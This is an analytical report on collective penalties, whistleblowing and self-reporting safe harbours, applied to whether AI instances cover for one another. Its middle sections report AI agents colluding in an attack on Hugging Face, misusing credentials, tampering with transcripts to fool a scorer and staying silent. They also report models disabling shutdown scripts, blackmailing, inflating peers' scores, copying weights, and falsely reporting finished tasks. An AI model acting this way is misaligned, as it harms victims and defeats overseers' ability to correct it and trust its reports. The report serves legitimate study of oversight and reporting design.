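| Could not cheat themselves | 25% | 19% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Rullo and colleagues conclude that people kept quiet about their compatriots because they had cheated too, not simply out of loyalty. But with only about 50 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a loyalty effect of around ten percentage points. The nationality of two strangers also had a surprisingly strong effect on cheating, although it did so in both experiments.

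If Rullo and colleagues are right, people are more willing to report a member of their own group when they themselves have done nothing wrong. A shared penalty could remove this difference between innocent and guilty members, since it would punish both.

### Asking witnesses directly

Witnesses may reveal much more if asked. At the end of each experiment, Rullo and colleagues asked participants whether a table correctly showed each partner's winnings. Among participants in the second experiment who could also cheat and had British partners, only 5% had reported the cheat unprompted, but 63% said when asked that the cheat's figure was wrong. Answering took less effort than writing a message, and participants could say that a number was wrong without accusing anyone.

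*Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) likewise found in a laboratory experiment that a simple command made insiders more likely to report misconduct. So did rewards for reporting and fines for staying silent. Unlike a fine for silence, a direct question doesn't require the authority to find out who knew about the misconduct. A false answer is also easier to prove than silence.

Some people who don't volunteer information would answer a simple question truthfully, so a manager who receives few reports may be wrong to assume that people are afraid or loyal to one another. But truthful witnesses in these experiments didn't bring a penalty on their whole group. People may be less willing to answer truthfully if they and their colleagues will lose money or jobs as a result.

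### Penalty scope and reporting

The table shows what the researchers varied in each study and what they measured.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Measured misconduct | Measured reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapkovski | Collective or individual penalty | Yes | No |
| *The Effect of Individual and Group Punishment on Individual and Group-Based Dishonesty* | Collective, individual or no penalty | Yes | No |
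| Mengel and colleagues | Collective, individual or no penalty | Yes, as lack of cooperation | No |
| Schild | Collective penalty or none | Yes | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | Collective penalty, stated expectation or neither | Yes | No |
| Clayton | Severity of an individual penalty | No | Yes |
| Experiment in Jena and Munich | Severity and certainty of an individual penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Bergemann and Aven | Group cohesion and the place of the wrongdoer, but no penalty | No | Yes |
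| Rullo and colleagues | Partners' nationality and the opportunity to cheat, but no penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Schmolke and Utikal | Rewards, commands and fines for silence | No | Yes |

The German experiment comes closest to testing the theory because every group faced a shared loss, but reporting a colleague didn't change the chance of that loss. A player who had earned 1,000 points lost an average of 3 points (0.3%) from a colleague's risky choice, and would have had to pay 10 points to report it. Some players said afterwards that they hadn't reported anyone because a report wouldn't reduce the risk to the group.

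If a report made the shared loss certain, as in the theory, the same player would lose all 1,000 points plus the fee by reporting. Some players might still report because they disapproved of the misconduct or wanted to stop it, but the experiment doesn't show how many would.

Researchers could test this by changing only who loses money after a report. In some groups, only the offender would lose money. In others, every member would lose the same amount. In the rest, everyone except the person who reported would lose that amount. The theory predicts the fewest reports when every member loses money, including the reporter. The computer would record every offence, so the researchers would also know how much misconduct went unreported.

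Real workplaces usually lack such a record. Suppose a factory cancels a whole team's bonus whenever it records an injury, and recorded injuries then fall by half. The work may have become safer, or injured workers may be keeping quiet to protect their colleagues' bonuses. Researchers could check by comparing injuries that are easy to hide with injuries that aren't. If recorded sprains fall by half but broken bones don't fall, workers are probably hiding some of their sprains. Broken bones are fairly rare, though, so researchers might need data from many factories to see the difference.

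## Whether instances of one model would cover for each other

An instance that sees another instance of its model break the rules is in much the same position as an innocent witness in a group that is punished collectively. But a model-wide penalty can deter it from reporting only if it knows about the penalty, cares whether the model continues, and expects its report to trigger the penalty. "Cares" here means only that the prospect of losing the model changes what the instance does, whether or not it feels anything.

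The threat of withdrawal discourages an instance from reporting only if the instance knows of the threat, believes a report makes withdrawal more likely, and cares whether the model survives. Suppose an instance believes that a developer withdraws a model after 10% of the break-ins it learns about, and that an unreported break-in has a 20% chance of coming to light anyway. A report then raises the chance of withdrawal from 2% to 10%. If the instance cares about the model's survival, that increase is a reason not to report. If it doesn't care, or has never heard of such withdrawals, the increase won't affect its decision, though it may still keep quiet for other reasons.

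### What an instance knows and cares about

An instance can learn about a penalty from its training data, its instructions or something it reads during its task. A model trained before July 2026 can't know from its weights that OpenAI deactivated the model behind the Hugging Face attack, though later models may. But people have written for decades about switching off machines that misbehave, so most models probably have a general idea that it could happen.

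It is less clear that instances care. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises tests by the research group Palisade, in which a model had a task to finish and a script was due to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 altered or disabled the script 79 times out of 100 when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and 7 times out of 100 when explicitly told to allow it. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. In other tests, several models tried to blackmail an executive who planned to shut them down.

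These tests were contrived, and an instance that resists shutdown may only be trying to finish its task. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported a Google DeepMind finding that supports this reading. Scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when researchers removed language that stressed the importance of the goal. The shutdown script also ended only one run, so an instance might resist the interruption of its own work without trying to keep the model in use.

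"Losing the model" can also mean either that the developer takes it off the market but keeps the weights, or that it deletes them. Kahn notes that in its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic tells Claude it will try to preserve the weights of models it no longer offers. An instance of Claude that believed this would have less reason to fear a withdrawal.

An instance may also have little idea what a report would lead to. It often can't tell who would read the report, and the reader might do nothing, fix a faulty test or withdraw the model.

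### Short lives and similar choices

Much of the theory about silence in human groups assumes that members expect to keep dealing with each other. In Muehlheusser and Roider's theory, a colleague keeps quiet to save a partnership. An instance that stops when its task is done has no partnership to save, and it will no longer be running when a regulator acts three months later. A model-wide penalty could influence such an instance only if the instance cares about other instances or about the model itself.

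Instances usually share little memory either. An instance that reports another won't normally meet it again, so the offender can't retaliate or return a favour. A custom of punishing informers would have to come from training or develop anew each time a group of instances found a way to communicate.

Instances with the same weights also tend to make similar choices in similar situations. Suppose 100 people see an offence and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 99.4%. If 100 instances all make the same choice, the chance remains 5%. Real instances fall between these extremes, because their contexts differ and their outputs are partly random. Still, a developer that relies on many instances to watch one another may have far fewer independent witnesses than it thinks. The similarity can also help, because training that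 makes one instance willing to report will probably make most of them willing.

### Silence during the Hugging Face attack

The best evidence outside designed experiments comes from the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 95% of the agents were instances of OpenAI's unreleased research model and about 5% of GPT‑5.6 Sol.

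OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets may be impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software service. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board.

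About 700 of them joined the attack. Among 533 agents already active on the board when it began, more than 90% took part. Their main aim was to find out how the test was scored. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scoring program and 21 wanted to help peers. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them.

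The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. An automated search for agents that had considered alerting humans to the misconduct returned ten results, of which three to six were genuine. None of those agents alerted anyone.

An AI system that analysed these few cases gave three main reasons. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their task, some saw no easy way to reach a human but hadn't looked for one, and others treated the message board as the proper authority. One agent, for example, saw a private key exposed in some logs and called for urgent containment, but addressed its warning to the board.

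Fear of a penalty on the model was not among the reasons. This is some evidence that it played little part, since the agents wrote quite openly about cheating and might have been as open about wanting to protect their model. But there are only three to six cases, and an agent's written reasoning may not include everything that influences its conduct.

The attack was also a poor test of the theory. OpenAI deactivated the research model only afterwards, and Wijk and colleagues describe no warning to the agents that misconduct could lead to this. The attack does show that instances can keep quiet without such a threat. If OpenAI had announced a model-wide penalty in June, an observer might have blamed the penalty for a silence that would have happened anyway.

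It is also hard to estimate a general reporting rate from this silence. Nearly all of the 1,300 agents were instances of one model, working on one kind of test and reading the same messages, so their silence is closer to one observation than to 1,300. If they had decided independently and none had reported, the true rate would probably be below about 0.23%.

### Restraint without reporting

At least one agent worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets, described this in its reasoning as malicious activity and declined to join the attack. It had gained nothing from the misconduct, but it didn't alert a human.

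Other agents limited what they did. One found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to for ethical reasons, although it kept using credentials it had no right to use. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board for consent, and it obeyed when a different agent vetoed the idea because the email would amount to manipulating a real person.

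The veto resembles what defenders of collective sanctions hope for, because one member of a group restrained another. But nobody had threatened a shared penalty, and the objection stayed inside the group. The agent that objected to the email was itself a leading participant in the attack. An authority that relied on these agents to police one another would have got a little restraint but would not have received any information from them.

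### Altruism, and a penalty the agents tried to avoid

Many agents took risks for one another. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of completing their task but would give the others useful information about the scoring. One noted that its run would end before it could see the result, and called the act altruistic. Another hesitated to end its run early because it had a large budget left, but agreed after other agents urged it to.

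This altruism had limits. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment abandoned its own attempt because it judged the risk to its task too great. Coordinators mostly recruited agents that were nearly out of budget or believed they had already failed, so the volunteers often had little to lose. Training may also explain some of the helpfulness. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, so they may have treated other agents' requests as instructions.

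If an instance will give up its own chance of success to help others, it might also keep quiet to protect them. Even an instance about to end could keep quiet for the sake of those that would continue. But the agents were helping each other pass a test, and nothing in the investigation shows that they cared whether their model would still be running in August.

The agents did respond to a penalty they expected, although it would have fallen on individual agents rather than on the whole model. They believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer improperly, but OpenAI had no such check. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% managed small alterations, mostly as tests. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the improper answers, so that the newcomers wouldn't be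 disqualified too.

This is the clearest sign in the case that an expected penalty can lead AI agents to hide what they have done. The penalty was a failed task for one instance. It mattered to the agents because they were trying to pass. Wherever they explained the tampering in their written reasoning, their aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. A model-wide penalty would have a similar effect only if the agents cared as much about the model's future as about their scores.

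### Who analysed the transcripts

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to instances of GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent made a malicious change to a private repository and described it as harmless, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand and found no deliberate lies in Sol's analysis, but they couldn't rule them out.

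Much of the evidence on whether instances report one another therefore depends on reports by instances of an implicated model. If those instances were generally charitable, they may have failed to report some of the concealment the investigators were looking for. They are less likely to have left out cases where agents alerted humans, because those cases would have reflected well on the agents.

OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the published account, and it limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing further that mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they tried not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

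### Protecting another model from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, tested more directly whether AI models will act to save one another. It covered eight models, including GPT‑5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In a fictional company, one model (the critic) had a routine task that would lead to another model's shutdown if done properly. Nobody told the critic to protect this peer. The table shows the tasks as a later replication describes them.

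| The critic's task | What would happen if the critic did it properly | What counted as protecting the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade a year of poor financial results | The lowest grade, and shutdown | Giving a better grade |
| Score a set of failing answers | A failing score, and shutdown | Giving a passing score |
| Score the answers, with access to the shutdown settings | A failing score, and shutdown | Turning the shutdown off |
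| Score the answers, with and without monitoring | Shutdown in both cases | Complying only when monitored |
| Move or delete files on a server that is about to close (two tasks) | The loss of the peer's weights | Saving the weights elsewhere |

The critic also learned how well it had worked with the peer in the past. A good peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and a bad one 2.1. The critic found this information in a company file in some versions, and in its instructions or a stored memory in others.

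All eight models protected peers in some way, even peers they recognised as uncooperative. They did so more for peers they had worked with successfully. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a good peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. These rates are among the highest and are not typical. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing tasks that would shut down a peer and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal.

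Comparing good and bad peers serves as a control, because the task stays the same while the relationship changes. For inflated scores, the researchers also subtracted a baseline rate, so that ordinary marking errors wouldn't count as protection. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. DeepMind had mainly attributed the earlier results on self-preservation to that kind of emphasis. Song also said her team didn't know why the models behaved this way. The models might be playing a role, copying patterns from their training data or applying lessons about avoiding harm too broadly.

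*Peer Preservation in LLMs* independently repeated the main tests on five of the models. In most scenarios, the models again protected a peer more when their relationship with it was better. The rates for GPT‑5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 in some cases. Potter and colleagues also got results different from their published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, even when the model's name is unchanged.

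The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the critics protected humans about as much as AI peers. This fits better with a general reluctance to seriously harm a colleague than with loyalty to other AIs, which would be a hard way to explain it. The reluctance might be a side effect of training models to be considerate.

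Longer reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more, but made GPT‑5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protect them less. In a family of Qwen models, smaller models generally protected peers more, though not every decrease in size increased protection. If the tendency varies this much between models and settings, results from one model are weak evidence of how instances of another would behave.

### Whether protection amounts to a cover-up

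Giving a failing peer a passing score is similar to hiding misconduct. In both cases, someone entitled to an honest account gets a false one because an honest one would lead to a shutdown. The critic knows what an honest report would trigger, whereas an instance in an ordinary task usually doesn't. These experiments therefore show that the consequences of a report can affect whether a model reports honestly.

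But the peer had done its job badly and hadn't broken into anything. A model might inflate a peer's score and still report a crime. The critics had also been asked directly for an assessment, whereas nobody had asked the agents at Hugging Face about one another. Some of the protective acts, such as copying weights to another server, go far beyond keeping quiet.

More importantly, the shutdown in Potter and colleagues' study threatened only the peer. The result is closest to Clayton's finding that students were less likely to report a cheat who faced a severe punishment, because in both cases the witness had nothing to lose personally. A model-wide penalty would also stop the witness from running. Potter and colleagues describe the peer as another model, so their rates may not apply to instances that share weights and could see each other as copies of themselves.

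One result suggests that a threat to both a model and its peer might motivate the model more strongly than a threat to the peer alone. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in an average of 31% of trials when it had information about a peer, compared with 1% when it had none. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it shut down, its peer would "lose its partner". Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* treats the two tendencies as separate stages of a broader problem. A model-wide penalty would involve both at once, because the same report would end the witness and its peers. Nobody has yet measured whether the two effects combine.

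### Leniency toward their own actions

An instance can also fail to report misconduct because it doesn't think the conduct is wrong. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes and emails. Each action appeared sometimes as the model's own previous step and sometimes in a fresh conversation.

Models were more lenient toward what looked like their own work. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve a code change based on malicious instructions hidden in the files when the change appeared to be their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias.

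However, telling a model that it had written something had only a very weak effect. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just taken, and much weaker or absent for the work of other models or people. This leniency seems to depend mainly on the context an instance has built up, not on whether it shares weights with the offender. An instance with a fresh context may therefore judge another instance's misconduct quite strictly.

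That is fairly good news for peer reports, but a witness that uses another agent's exploit has taken the action itself, so it may then judge the exploit more leniently. At Hugging Face, most agents on the board joined the attack soon after they learned about it, which left few uninvolved witnesses. Khullar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models preferred text from systems similar to themselves, so some bias toward related models may remain. Their own tests measured ratings, and an instance can recognise an action as dangerous without reporting it.

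### When AI agents report wrongdoing

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) says that reports by one AI agent about another may be the hardest kind to justify, because it isn't clear how much agents learn about each other's behaviour. How much they learn depends heavily on the setting. Agents working in isolation may know nothing about one another, but those on the July message board could read one another's plans in detail. The paper also argues that present systems are closer to auditors than to whistleblowers, since their designers don't build them to recognise that their own operation might be illegal or unethical. The agents at Hugging Face often recognised that they were doing something wrong, so a lack of awareness doesn't explain their silence.

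A model may also file a false report for reasons other than loyalty. In *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, AI models managed an AI subordinate that wouldn't do its work. Every model from a developer other than Anthropic eventually threatened the subordinate, and Grok and Gemini also falsely reported that the task was complete. Anthropic's models did neither. Since Grok and Gemini had just threatened the subordinate, they probably lied to hide a failure rather than to protect a colleague. However, the experiment did not penalize the group, and some of the models showed signs of knowing that they were in a test.

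Agents working in groups do not always stay silent about misconduct. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes both cheating and whistleblowing in systems where AI research agents share tools and build on one another's work. An agent can evidently object to misconduct through the same tools that let it spread.

### How AI agents respond to penalties

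AI agents may not respond to penalties as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) simulated a public goods game with four AI players, each with 20 tokens per round. In the original experiment with people, the chance to punish one another raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. Among the AI agents, it lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The simulation used different punishment rules, so differences between people and AI agents may not explain the whole gap.

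AI agents also seem reluctant to punish one another when doing so would leave them worse off. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules they should live under. In 30 runs, no group proposed that members take a loss to punish other members. The groups did propose penalties, but they left the system or an overseer to apply them. This fits the way agents at Hugging Face helped one another, but it also suggests that a group of instances might not punish an informer.

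Simple learning programs respond to penalties more predictably. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes pricing programs that learn by trial and error. As the penalty for charging more than the market average grew, collusion fell almost to zero. But those programs adjusted their behaviour after each penalty. Withdrawing a finished model doesn't change its weights, so its instances have to anticipate a penalty they have never experienced.

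These studies varied whether a penalty existed or how large it was. No published experiment appears to have tested whether witnesses' reporting changes when the penalty falls on every instance of a model rather than on one.

### An experiment on who bears the penalty

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. While working on an ordinary task, an instance would come across clear evidence in a shared log that another instance of the same model had broken a rule, and it would have a simple way to alert a human. Its instructions would explain what happens after a confirmed violation. Four versions of the instructions would vary whether the penalty stops only the offending instance or the whole model, and whether an instance that reports is exempt. A fifth version with no penalty would give a baseline.

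An innocent witness needs no exemption when the penalty falls only on the offender, so the offender-only version is a useful control. If mentioning an exemption still increases reports in that version, the wording itself must be encouraging them, perhaps by suggesting that reports are welcome. For example, if the exemption raised reporting from 60% to 62% under the offender-only penalty and from 40% to 55% under the model-wide one, the wording would account for about 2 of the 15 points and the protection for about 13.

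The pattern of results could also indicate what the instances care about, if anything. The table shows the results we would expect in each case, compared with the version without a penalty.

| What the witness cares about | Penalty on the offender only | Penalty on the model, no exemption | Penalty on the model, reporter exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the penalties | No change | No change | No change |
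| Its own survival | No change | Fewer reports | No change |
| The survival of all instances | Slightly fewer reports | Far fewer reports | Far fewer reports |
| The offender's survival | Fewer reports | Fewer reports | Fewer reports |

An exemption would do very little to encourage a witness to report if it cares about all the other instances. In the earlier example of a group with ten other members, a penalty of 100 and a q of 0.2, the exemption stopped working if the witness gave each colleague's loss 1/40 of the weight it gave its own. With 1,199 other instances, the exemption would stop working at a weight of about 1/4,800.

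If the baseline reporting rate is near zero, as at Hugging Face, no penalty can lower it noticeably, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the scope of the penalty is irrelevant. The task would therefore need an obvious reporting channel and perhaps a general instruction to raise concerns. Some runs should contain no misconduct, so that researchers can tell whether instances are recognising violations or reporting everything.

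After each run, the researchers should ask the instance what it thought would happen if it reported, because the behavior of an instance that missed or disbelieved the penalty can't show whether the penalty affects reporting. They could also ask it directly whether it had seen a violation, since people in Rullo and colleagues' experiments revealed far more when asked than they had volunteered.

Making the threat believable would be harder. A university can't withdraw a commercial model, so an instance might guess that the threat is fictional. Researchers could instead stop every instance in the trial when one reports, a real but much milder collective penalty. A developer could go further by making the retirement date of a research model it already planned to retire depend on the reports.

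The number of runs shouldn't be an obstacle. About 390 in each version would usually be enough to detect a fall in reporting from 60% to 50%, and about 760 to detect a ten-point difference in the effect of the exemption. But even thousands of runs of one model on one task would only show how that model behaves on that task, so the researchers would need to test several models and many kinds of misconduct. They should also include human offenders and offenders that are instances of a different model, because otherwise a reluctance to report anyone could look like loyalty among copies.

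## Safe harbours for developers that report themselves

The law can change a developer's incentives without settling what AI instances care about. A safe harbour can do this by removing or reducing penalties for those who report their own misconduct and meet stated conditions. Existing safe harbours mostly waive fines and similar punishments, but an AI developer may lose far more from the withdrawal of its model.

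Suppose, as before, that an incident would cost a developer $500 million if it became known: $400 million in sales lost while the model is off the market, $60 million in fines and $40 million in compensation for victims. If a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered and there is no surcharge for concealment, staying silent costs the developer $100 million on average. The developer has a financial reason to report only if the safe harbour brings the cost of reporting below $100 million.

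### The parts of a safe harbour

The table shows what reporting would cost under different rules.

| Rules for a developer that reports | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $500 million |
| Fine waived | $440 million |
| Fine waived and model stays on sale | $40 million |
| Fine waived and model stays on sale, but with a 20% chance that the developer turns out not to qualify | $132 million |
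| Fine waived and model stays on sale, but the report leads to another $70 million in lawsuits | $110 million |
| Fine waived and model stays on sale, but publicity costs another $50 million in sales | $90 million |
| Nothing waived, but an independent body receives the report and keeps the developer's name secret | $100 million |

Waiving the fine alone does little, because $440 million is still far more than $100 million. The safe harbour also has to limit the withdrawal.

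Most programmes exclude some conduct, such as crimes or deliberate violations, so that nobody can escape punishment for it by reporting it. But a developer then has to guess whether its own incident will qualify. In the example, a 14% chance of losing the protection is enough to leave the developer better off staying silent, so vague exclusions can discourage reporting even when the safe harbour is otherwise generous.

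A deadline stops the developer from waiting to see whether anyone else finds out. Suppose reporting costs $40 million, there is a 20% chance that an outsider will find the incident, and the developer would always get enough warning to report first. Without a deadline, waiting costs only $8 million on average, because the developer reports only if an outsider is about to expose the incident. If the protection expires after ten days, waiting longer brings an expected loss of $100 million, so the developer does better to report on time. However, a deadline that runs from the day of discovery also rewards a developer for investigating slowly or not looking.

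The outcome also depends on who receives the report. Reporting to the regulator exposes the incident. If the report goes to an independent body that keeps names confidential, the chance of exposure stays at 20%, so the developer neither gains nor loses by reporting. Any leak then makes reporting worse than staying silent. If there is a 30% chance that somebody will recognise the developer from an anonymous report, the overall chance of exposure rises to 44% and the expected loss to $220 million. This could be a serious problem for AI, because only a few companies run the most capable models and the details of an attack may point to one of them.

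Keeping a developer's reports out of court reduces the lawsuits they can provoke, and publishing the lessons without the developer's name limits the damage to its sales. But victims may need the report to prove their claims, and customers may want to know which model was at fault.

### Pilots' reports to NASA

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official with a commercial pilot's licence, recounts clipping the corner of controlled airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction to "remain clear", and he thought the controller had cleared him to enter. He reported himself to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

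Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA returns the identifying strip of the report form to the reporter, keeps no copy, and deletes other identifying details. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports and may not use them for enforcement. If the FAA learns of the violation from someone else, such as a controller, the pilot can show the returned strip as proof of having filed a report and avoid a fine or a suspended licence.

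This waiver has four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
4. The pilot reported within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA may still record a violation, which can prevent a pilot who has used the waiver from getting another for five years. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached, so the system mainly protects people who report near misses and minor violations.

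Filing a report doesn't make a pilot's violation more likely to be discovered, and it removes most of the penalty if the violation is discovered anyway. A developer with equivalent protection would expect to lose $8 million by reporting (a 20% chance of paying $40 million in compensation) instead of $100 million by staying silent.

The FAA first tried to run the programme itself. Pilots' and controllers' organisations opposed this, partly because they believed the agency had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how the FAA brought in NASA as an "honest broker" in 1976. The programme then received more than 5,000 reports a year, although its designers had expected 2,000. Some led to practical improvements, such as the resurfacing of a dangerously slick runway at a major airport.

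An advisory committee judged the system a success in 1979 and found 97% of its data relevant to safety. But the committee included representatives of people who benefited from the waiver, and the FAA's own answers to its questions were largely negative. The number of useful reports also doesn't measure how many accidents the system prevented.

### The dispute over the waiver

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the waiver while keeping reports anonymous. He argued that the waiver weakened deterrence. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but the waiver had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the total. Bond also complained about token reports. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they thought they might have come close to a violation.

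John Burton, a congressman who oversaw the agency, replied that the waiver wasn't responsible for most of the lost cases. By his count, the FAA lost about 28% of them because it failed to ask NASA in time whether a report existed, and another 40% because of faults in its own equipment or procedures. That leaves about a third that the waiver could explain. Supporters accepted that some pilots abused the waiver but thought the information was worth it. Only about 3% of reports concerned matters the FAA might have punished. A report filed for protection can also be useful, because a pilot who nearly broke a rule may have been in danger.

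Bond thought anonymity made the waiver unnecessary. But with anonymity alone, the developer in the example does no better by reporting than by staying silent, and any risk of a leak means it does worse. Many pilots distrusted the FAA, so they would probably have assumed some risk of a leak.

The eventual compromise kept the waiver but limited it to the person who filed the report. One report had previously protected everyone involved in an incident, so the change meant that people could no longer rely on a colleague's report for protection.

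### Environmental violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency divides a fine into two parts, one for the gravity of the violation and one for the money the company saved by breaking the law. A company that discloses a violation and meets all nine conditions of the agency's audit policy pays none of the gravity part, but the agency can still collect the savings.

Suppose a company has a 20% chance of being caught and faces a $500 million fine, $50 million of which represents what it saved through the violation. Leaving aside the cost of repairs, it pays $50 million if it reports itself and expects to lose $100 million if it stays silent. If the savings were $150 million, silence would be cheaper. At this chance of discovery, the policy therefore makes reporting cheaper only if the savings are less than a fifth of the fine. This may be a sensible limit, because waiving the savings too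 would let companies keep the profit from a violation by confessing to it.

Goldberg Segalla, a law firm, lists several conditions of the EPA's self-disclosure policy. The company must find the violation through an audit or a compliance system, disclose it within 21 days, and do so before the agency would have found it. It must also correct the violation and prevent it from recurring, so reporting alone isn't enough. In return, the agency promises not to recommend criminal prosecution or routinely request audit reports. The policy doesn't cover serious harm to public health or the environment, according to EPA's *Compliance Incentives*.

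Arlen and Kraakman pointed out that strict penalties can discourage companies from looking for misconduct. Rewarding companies that audit themselves addresses this problem. OpenAI's search of its old training runs looks like the kind of systematic audit the EPA wants to encourage. But OpenAI would have missed the deadline for the Medicare breach, because it told Australia at least 29 days after documenting it. It might also have failed to qualify in the case of the German wiki, because outside researchers published first.

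Under one of the EPA's conditions, a violation doesn't qualify for leniency if the company found it through monitoring that the law already requires. This condition would be awkward to copy, because if a law required developers to monitor their agents, they would be denied leniency for most of what the monitoring found.

### Cartel leniency

Competition authorities use safe harbours against cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices. Only the first member to report gets a full exemption. Suppose two companies in a cartel would each lose $500 million if exposed, and the chance of exposure is 20% if neither reports. Each expects to lose $100 million. If one believes there is a 50% chance that the other will report first, its expected loss from staying silent rises to $300 million. It can avoid this loss by reporting immediately, so each company is more likely to confess if it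 fears that the other will.

A developer whose model misbehaves usually has no partner that might report the incident first. But other companies sometimes know about the incident too. One testing vendor was linked to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If the vendor could win leniency by reporting first, the developers would have a reason to report quickly.

The rule fits cartels better than shared faults, though. Once one cartel member has confessed, the authority may have most of the evidence it needs against the rest. If five developers use the same faulty test set-up, a regulator would want all five to report, since each may know about different failures. The regulator could instead exempt every developer that reported within ten days of discovering its own incident, although this would weaken the race to report first.

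### A reporting exchange for AI

On 4 August 2026, participants in the industry group Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Its drafters included Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Nvidia's Justin Boitano said the programme was modelled on ASRS, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). He compared the software that surrounds an agent and records its actions to an aircraft's flight recorder.

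Members would have to report when an AI system got into someone else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected a mistake. They would also have to report certain near misses. A developer couldn't avoid reporting an event by saying its model mistook the target for a simulation, because under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

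Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) study nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and compare reporting systems along seven dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to ASRS and SAFE.

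| Dimension | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Pilots, controllers and other individuals, to NASA | Participating organisations, to the exchange |
| Type of incident | Aviation safety | AI security |
| How far the danger got | Mainly hazards and near misses | Actual breaches and certain near misses |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary to join, but members must report |
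| Who knows the reporter's identity | NASA, until it removes the name | The exchange, and affected organisations |
| What follows | Warnings, studies and a public database | Analysis, recommended controls and some public reports |

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. A regulator that wants to punish companies needs to know which company was responsible, but companies may not volunteer information to an agency that can fine them. One solution is to run a separate system for each goal, as aviation does. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects reports for learning, and the FAA can still punish violations it discovers through other channels.

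SAFE is also meant for learning, but it lacks two of the protections that ASRS offers. Axios notes that it has no formal safe harbour, and Accascina points out that it has no public body in the role NASA plays for ASRS. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". In the example, a developer that followed the SAFE rules would notify the victims and then face the full $500 million, because nobody has promised to waive any of it.

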